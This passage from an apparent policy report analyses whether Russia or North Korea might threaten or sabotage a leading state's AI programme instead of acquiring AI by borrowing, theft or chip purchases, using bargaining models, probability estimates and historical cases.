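If Russia can't do enough damage, it has to rely on the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja discuss an objection by Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, who argue that refusing would leave the leader little worse off than giving in, since stopping the project means losing it, while refusing means losing it only if the sabotage works. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the leader would still have to pay to protect its data centres, and that the threat might steer it away from the riskiest kinds of research. That seems right, but these effects would only slow the leader down a little.

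A nuclear laggard could make refusal more dangerous for the leader by threatening cities or military bases. This would bring back the problem that the threat is far larger than the demand, and at the worst moment, because the leader would be most tempted to keep going when it thought it was about to win.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change, as they did with mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They think governments will come to see a bid for superintelligence as an act of war once they understand it. If so, a Russian threat would look less like blackmail and more like self-defence, and other countries might support it. This shift in governments' views had not happened by the end of 2026, when the American government still treated AI training as ordinary business.

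### From China to Russia and North Korea

Delaney is one of the few people in this debate to estimate probabilities. He reduces the argument to three claims, each assuming the previous ones are true. He gives about a 70% chance that China will expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to topple the Communist Party or end China's status as a great power, about 60% to Chinese attacks delaying American AI by at least six months, and another 60% to the United States backing down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three claims are true.

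The figures are one person's judgement. The result is the chance that sabotage or the threat of it holds American AI back by at least six months, not the chance that China gets any technology. Another reader of the essay thought the 70% much too high, because ageing party officials would find superintelligence outlandish and Chinese companies could always say they were close behind.

Delaney gives no figures for other countries, but he remarks that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, since it cannot otherwise compete in AI, and that would raise the figure for attacks. Other factors would lower Russia's figures. Its arsenal is much larger than China's, its president has played down the value of an AI lead, and it could leave the sabotage to China, because a single state that disabled the American project would protect all the others. The table adds rough guesses for Russia and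 North Korea to Delaney's figures, and the direction of each change is more reliable than its size.

| | China (Delaney) | Russia (guess) | North Korea (guess) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects the leader's AI to end its regime or its standing | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Attacks and delays the leader by six months or more | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| The leader backs down | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| All three | about 25% | 10% | about 2% |

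The North Korean column starts high because a small arsenal is easier to destroy or block and the regime already assumes Washington wants to remove it. It falls steeply at the second step. North Korea's hackers could harm an American company, but delaying the whole industry by six months would probably take an attack on South Korean memory plants or a nuclear explosion, and either could end the regime.

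Russia's figures depend more on beliefs that could change. If its leaders became certain that an American lead would end Russia's status as a great power, the first figure would rise to 100% and the product would double to 20%, with the other figures unchanged. They would probably also be more willing to attack, which would raise the product further.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI programme of its own, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' development or stealing their best models. Such a state would have little reason to threaten first, because a warning would give the leading state time to spread its computers over more sites and put its forces on alert.

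## When threats replace acquisition

A state that can still keep up by borrowing, stealing or buying AI has less reason to attack or threaten. Whether Russia or North Korea would ever make threats over AI therefore depends on how well these methods work for them, and on what they could do if the methods stopped working.

### Dominance and substitution

In game theory, an option dominates the others if it is at least as good as each of them in all circumstances and better in some. A state with a dominant option can choose it without knowing what its rivals will do. If borrowing dominated, for example, Moscow would not have to guess how Washington would react to theft or threats.

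Two options are substitutes if having one makes the other less useful, and complements if it makes the other more useful. Stolen weights and smuggled chips are complements, because a thief needs chips to run the weights. Threats and acquisition can be substitutes because both can reduce the danger from a leader's advantage. A successful threat may bring the lagging state no AI at all, but it can hold the leader back instead of helping the lagging state catch up.

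The table compares the options on the three aims a state behind in AI may have, and on their costs and risks. The entries are judgements.

| | Borrow | Steal models | Buy, rent or smuggle chips | Steal money | Threaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI good enough for the army and ministries | Yes, with a few servers | Yes, and better for hacking | Essential for running models | Only if somebody sells | Hardly, since the leader picks what to hand over |
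| Matching the leader | No | Only on the day of the theft | No | No | No, though it might slow the leader |
| Safety from a leader far ahead | Little | A little, by showing what an attacker could do | Little | Indirectly, by paying for missiles | Possibly |
| Cost | Almost nothing beyond hardware | Long work by skilled hackers or agents | Tens of thousands of dollars a chip | A small team of hackers | Little if it works, enormous if it fails |
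| Speed | Days | Months or years | Months | Minutes to steal, months to launder | Days to make, years to enforce |
| Ceiling | About three months behind, six or seven in hacking | The leader's newest model | Perhaps 10,000 chips for Russia, a few hundred for North Korea | What sellers will deliver | What the leader will concede |
| Likely reprisal | None | Sanctions, prosecutions, tighter security | Sanctions, seizures | Sanctions, frozen coins | Anything up to nuclear war |

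Borrowing is the best way to get AI that is good enough for an army and ministries. A downloaded model costs nothing, arrives within days and provokes nobody. But a hacking unit would do better with a stolen model, because developers withhold or weaken the models that are best at hacking.

Russia and North Korea could not match the leader with any of these options, or with all of them combined. If Russia stole a perfect copy of the best American model and ran it on all of the roughly 8,900 Nvidia chips that Indian companies shipped, the leader could still run about 56 copies for every Russian one, because a frontier cluster of 200,000 newer chips has about 56 times as much computing power. A threat could close that gap only by stopping both Washington and Beijing for years while Russia built an industry.

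Threats are also a worse way than theft to obtain a model. A thief gets the model the developer uses, and the developer may never notice. A government that gave in to a threat would choose what to hand over, and could send an old model or one with hidden flaws. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, argue that threats meant to force a concession work best when the challenger could credibly seize the item in dispute and carry out the threat with little harm to itself. A state with excellent hackers might be able to seize the weights, but it would then have little need for a threat.

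Threats have a large role only when a state wants safety from a leader far ahead, and even then it has alternatives. Decoys, better hidden launchers and additional missiles also make the leader's AI less dangerous, and they do not require the leader's cooperation. A threat over AI is worth considering only for the danger that remains after the state has taken such precautions and acquired what AI it can.

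### A threshold for threats

A simple model, developed for this report, shows how large the remaining danger has to be. Its numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the quantities involved.

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, describes a situation in which the victim of a threat can comply or resist, and the threatener can then accept the outcome or punish the victim. Ellsberg pointed out that punishing the victim usually harms the threatener too, which makes threats implausible from the start.

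Call the loss that the leader's compliance would avert B. Acquisition makes B smaller, because a state with good models of its own has less to fear from the leader's. C is the expected cost to the threatening state if the leader refuses. A refusal leads to war with a chance e, and the war costs W. Otherwise the state backs down, which costs it some credibility, r. So

C = eW + (1 − e)r.

Making the threat also has a cost K whatever the answer, for example because partners stop trading with a state that threatens war over AI. If p is the chance that the leader complies, the state gains B with probability p, pays C with probability 1 − p, and always pays K. The threat is worth making when pB − (1 − p)C − K is above zero, which is the same as

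p > (C + K) / (B + C).

If we score the loss from war as 200 and the loss from backing down as 5, and a refusal leads to war one time in ten, then the expected loss from a refusal is C = 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 5 = 24.5. The table gives the chance of compliance that a state would need.

| | Compliance averts a large loss (B = 100) | A medium loss (B = 50) | A small loss (B = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threat costs the state some partners (K = 10) | 28% | 46% | 100% |
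| The state is already isolated (K = 0) | 20% | 33% | 71% |

Acquiring foreign AI moves a state from the left of the table towards the right. A state with partners that could expect to lose 100 without foreign AI and 10 with it would need a threat to have a 28% chance of success before acquiring the AI, and to be certain of success afterwards. If making a threat would lose the state at least as much as compliance would avert, the threat is never worth making, however likely the leader is to give in.

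At the rate past threats have succeeded, a threat is worth making only when the danger is large. Demands by nuclear states have succeeded 20% to 30% of the time, depending on the counting method. If the chance is 30%, a state with partners should threaten only to avert a loss of more than about 90, which is nearly half the loss from a war. For an isolated state, the threshold is about 57. If the chance is 20%, the thresholds rise to 148 and 98, respectively.

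These averages may hide differences between opponents. Good Authority's *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence*, which uses Sechser's data on threats, concludes that the nuclear balance is fundamental to which states comply. If so, Russia would have better odds against China than against the United States. Past success rates are also an unreliable guide to new threats because of the selection of crises that Downes and Glaser describe. Governments seldom make threats that they expect to fail, so a state that threatened whenever it felt anxious would probably succeed less often than the record suggests.

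The model also treats the chance of war and the chance of compliance as separate numbers, although a threatener normally tries to raise the second by raising the first. Ellsberg listed four ways to make a threat more plausible:

- binding oneself irrevocably to carry it out;
- putting up a forfeit that one would lose by backing down;
- leaving the victim unsure what would be rational;
- appearing irrational, or being so.

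These methods make a threat more dangerous for the state that issues it. If a state binds itself so firmly that a refusal leads to war three times in ten, C rises to 63.5, and the threshold for a loss of 100 rises from 28% to 45%. A threat that was only just worthwhile before would remain so only if the leader became at least 17 percentage points more likely to give in. The loss from a nuclear war would also be far greater than 200. If it were 2,000, the chance of war would have to fall to about one in a hundred to keep the threshold at 28%, and a leader who knew the chance was that low would be less afraid to refuse.

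The model ignores that a dictator who backs down may lose power, and so can lose much more than his country does. It also doesn't account for sabotage that succeeds without the leading state's consent. Its most serious omission is time, because it covers one threat at one moment, while a state that is falling behind has to consider its position in a few years.

### Promises that a stronger leader would not keep

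War destroys things that both sides value, so two states should nearly always be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A deal may exist, but one state will later have a reason to break it, and no authority can force the states to keep it.

Fearon's main example is preventive war, in which a declining state fights a rising one early, while it still has a good chance of winning. He argues that the declining state may fear the terms it would have to accept in peacetime once its rival was stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. In 1914 German leaders worried that a growing Russian army would let Russia push harder in the Balkans, where it could endanger Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have preferred to promise restraint, but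 it would have had little reason to keep that promise once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this worry made Berlin much more willing to risk war, though he doubts that it caused the war by itself.

Russia's position today partly resembles Germany's then. Its nuclear arsenal makes it strong now, but it may expect American AI to weaken it. The United States could promise not to exploit its lead, but would struggle to make that promise binding. Delaney discusses building into American models a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments, along with a duty to block any attempt to build a model without the rule. He thinks the United States may be unwilling to constrain itself that much. A threat that produced only a promise would therefore avert little of the loss, and B would be small even if the leader complied.

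Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when the problem becomes severe enough to cause a war. Fighting breaks out when power shifts so much in a single period that the shift is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. In the simplest version, where both states care a great deal about the future, the condition is

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning a war, and d is the share of the stakes that a war would destroy. If war destroys a tenth of the stakes, a shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys half or more, no shift is large enough, because a chance can't rise by more than 100 points.

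A nuclear war would destroy far more than half of anything Russia wanted to protect, so Powell's condition gives no reason to expect one over AI. The condition fits sabotage better. If sabotage destroyed only 2% of the stakes, a shift in power of about two percentage points would justify it. The comparison is rough because war in Powell's model settles the dispute permanently, while sabotage only delays the shift and a state would have to repeat it.

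Fearon and Powell both model changes in power, and in their models a gap that stays the same size does not cause war. Russia has lived with a much smaller economy than America's for decades. A fast-growing AI lead could be more dangerous than a larger one that has stopped growing, because the state behind would expect its position to get much worse soon.

Fearon also describes a peaceful alternative, in which a rising state gives away some of its new strength to avoid being attacked. European powers that gained territory in past centuries often let their rivals make compensating gains. A leader in AI could do something similar by letting open models circulate or selling some chips. But a concession can also make the other side more dangerous. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because Finnish leaders expected Stalin to use them to demand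 more, and the refusal led to war.

Powell explains why some concessions are safer than others. In a model of concessions that Fearon published later, the side giving way never does better by fighting as long as each concession changes the military balance only a little. War becomes possible when a single concession would shift the balance sharply, as when a state gives up a mountain pass. An older open AI model is a small concession, but an AI model that could break into almost any network would be more like the pass, and the leading state would have good reason to refuse it even to another state it wanted to calm.

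People disagree about how dangerous this makes competition over AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before one state develops it. *Peaceful Uncertainty* gives a reason to think the risk is lower. Models of commitment problems usually assume that states can foresee how power will shift, but real governments have to guess from past and present capabilities. When models include that uncertainty, commitment problems can still cause war, but less often. The military value of AI is especially hard to predict, so the Russian government could reasonably wait for better evidence before doing anything drastic.

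Waiting is easier if the government can see what its rival is doing. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment. If rivals can see the investment, the threat of a preventive war deters it, and peace holds. If a state can hide its investment, it may be tempted to finish a weapon before its rivals find out, and the rivals may attack on suspicion. Their example is the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003.

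American companies build their data centres in plain view, yet no rival has tried to stop them by threatening war. This suggests that Russia doesn't expect a large enough shift in power, or doubts that a threat would be believed. Hidden progress in algorithms could produce the suspicion that Debs and Monteiro describe. However, they find that attacks based on suspicion are more likely when preventive war is more effective, and Russia has no quick way to end the American programme.

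### What would make a state switch

A state becomes more likely to make threats if B grows, K shrinks, or the leader becomes more likely to comply. China's policy affects both B and K. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, Russia could turn to American open models, and its loss would be too small to justify a threat. If American companies stopped publishing too, B would grow with every new closed model. If China's models stayed open but fell behind, free access to them would help Russia less than it does now. If China had already stopped sharing its models and chips, Russia would have less to lose by angering China.

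Better security at the laboratories could have a similar effect. Delaney thinks a laggard that can keep stealing weights might never face a large lead, and it would lose that reassurance if the laboratories reached SL5. This matters most for China, because Russia and North Korea may never have managed such a theft.

Acquisition would also do less for a laggard if compute came to matter more than weights. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend on both the capability of its AI systems and the number of chips it has to run them. If they are right, Russia could steal every new American model and still fall further behind. Acquisition is also a recurring expense. Powell notes that a state may go to war because deterring an enemy forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat once. A laggard that needed several times as many chips every year just to keep its position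 could similarly conclude that making threats would cost less than continuing to acquire chips.

A lag that stays constant in months can still become more serious if progress speeds up. With training compute growing fivefold a year, a model three months behind has been trained with about two thirds as much compute as the leader's. If compute grew 25-fold a year, that share would fall to less than half. Growth could speed up like this if AI systems took over most of the work of designing their successors. The state that is behind would then have to respond to a sudden change with borrowed tools it had chosen when progress was slower.

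A threat can only have an effect if the state making it can see the leader's project and reach it. Barnett and Scher think that a world where states hold one another back by threatening sabotage is stable only if both conditions are met. They think both probably are now, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. A state that is behind might therefore have only a limited time in which the lead is large enough to frighten it and it can still see and reach the data centres.

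No single change on this list would be enough to make a state switch from acquisition to threats. A switch would be most likely if the lead grew quickly, came from compute that couldn't be stolen, and depended on chips in buildings that were easy to find. The United States already met some of these conditions in December 2026. But open models were still available, and neither Russia nor North Korea was saying publicly that American AI endangered its arsenal.

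### Cases that test the rule

France and Britain have nuclear weapons and are behind the United States in AI, but they don't threaten it. The model predicts this. B is small because neither country expects Washington to use AI to disarm it, and K is very large because a threat would wreck alliances and trade worth far more. With B = 10 and K = 100, the threshold is above 300%, so no threat could be worth making.

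*Hedging for Better Bets*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, helps to explain why a lagging state that is friendly with the leader stays calm. According to the article, preventive war is rational only when a declining state knows that the rising state's goals are incompatible with its own. A declining state that is unsure can limit its rival's growth in milder ways and learn from how the rival behaves.

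This is a weak test, because anyone can choose values of B and K that fit an ally. A more informative test is what such a state does when trust declines. In the 1950s and 1960s, French leaders began to doubt that the United States would risk its own cities to protect France. France built its own nuclear weapons and left NATO's military command, but it did not threaten Washington. This supports the idea that acquisition comes before threats, at least for a state that can afford it.

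The case is harder when a laggard's main supplier is also the leader it fears. If China pulled far ahead of the United States, for example, Russia would depend for models, and perhaps for chips, on the country whose lead endangered it. B and K would both be large. With B = 100 and K = 60, the threshold is 68%, far above past success rates.

China could keep K high by continuing to supply Russia, a modern version of the compensation that Fearon describes. Cutting Russia off completely would be riskier for China than a partial restriction, because Russia would have no future supplies left to lose. This is the hardest case for the rule. Downes and Glaser expect nuclear threats to be more likely when the threatener has a great deal at stake and more than its target, cannot get what it wants with conventional forces, isn't held back by norms, and has a nuclear advantage. Russia has a nuclear advantage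 over China but not over the United States.

Threats and theft could also complement each other. Suppose a state steals the leader's newest model, which the leader would normally replace after three months. If a threat delayed the replacement by six months, the stolen copy would equal the leader's best model for nine months instead of three. A state that was better at stealing models would then gain more from delaying the leader, so it would have more reason to make threats.

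Combining theft with threats would be difficult in practice. An open threat would lead the laboratories to tighten security and look for spies, and a hacker who used access to a laboratory's network to spoil a training run would probably lose that access. The state would therefore have to steal first and threaten afterwards, and after the delay it would need to steal again from more careful laboratories.

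North Korea already combines theft and military power in another way. Its stolen money helps pay for missiles, and the missiles make it dangerous for anyone to attack its hackers at home, without North Korea having to threaten anyone over AI. The United States has responded to the thefts with sanctions, indictments and frozen accounts, but not with military strikes.

### Russia and North Korea compared

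Russia has less need than North Korea to threaten. It has its own model builders and more modern chips, so it can get more from acquisition, and its much larger arsenal would survive an attack better. American restraint would therefore spare North Korea a larger loss, at least if its rulers understand what AI could do.

North Korea also appears to have fewer partners to lose. With B = 100, the model's threshold is 20% for an isolated state and 28% for a state like Russia that has some partners. But almost all of North Korea's official trade is with China, which would not welcome a crisis on its border, and Russia has become a good customer.

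Because North Korea is isolated, it has less to lose by making a threat, but it would suffer more than Russia if the threat failed and led to war. A war could end the regime within weeks, while Russia's leaders could hope that a limited clash would stay limited. If North Korea's loss from war is set at 500 instead of 200, C rises to 54.5, and the threshold is 35% even if it loses no partners by making a threat.

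Russia and North Korea would probably use threats to demand different things. Russia could demand that the United States not use AI to track Russian submarines or attack Russian command networks. That would be deterrence, and Moscow could present it as part of nuclear arms control, though it would have trouble checking whether Washington complied. North Korea has more experience of accepting limits on its own weapons in exchange for concessions, and it could ask for money or an end to sanctions. Demanding that American companies stop training models would suit it badly, because it would gain neither.

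If the American lead in AI grew sharply, North Korea would probably be the first state to react, by expanding its weapons programme. Building more launchers would be less risky for it than a confrontation over AI, and it already knows how to build them.

Russia seems more likely to make a threat explicitly about AI, and it would more likely do so during an existing conflict than in a separate crisis over AI. Delaney thinks Chinese attacks on American AI would seem less outlandish if a war over Taiwan had already begun. If the war in Ukraine drew in NATO, Russia would already have lost many of its remaining Western contacts and be risking escalation. Adding a demand about AI would then do Russia little further harm, although the country leading in AI would have even more reason to keep any military advantage AI gave it.
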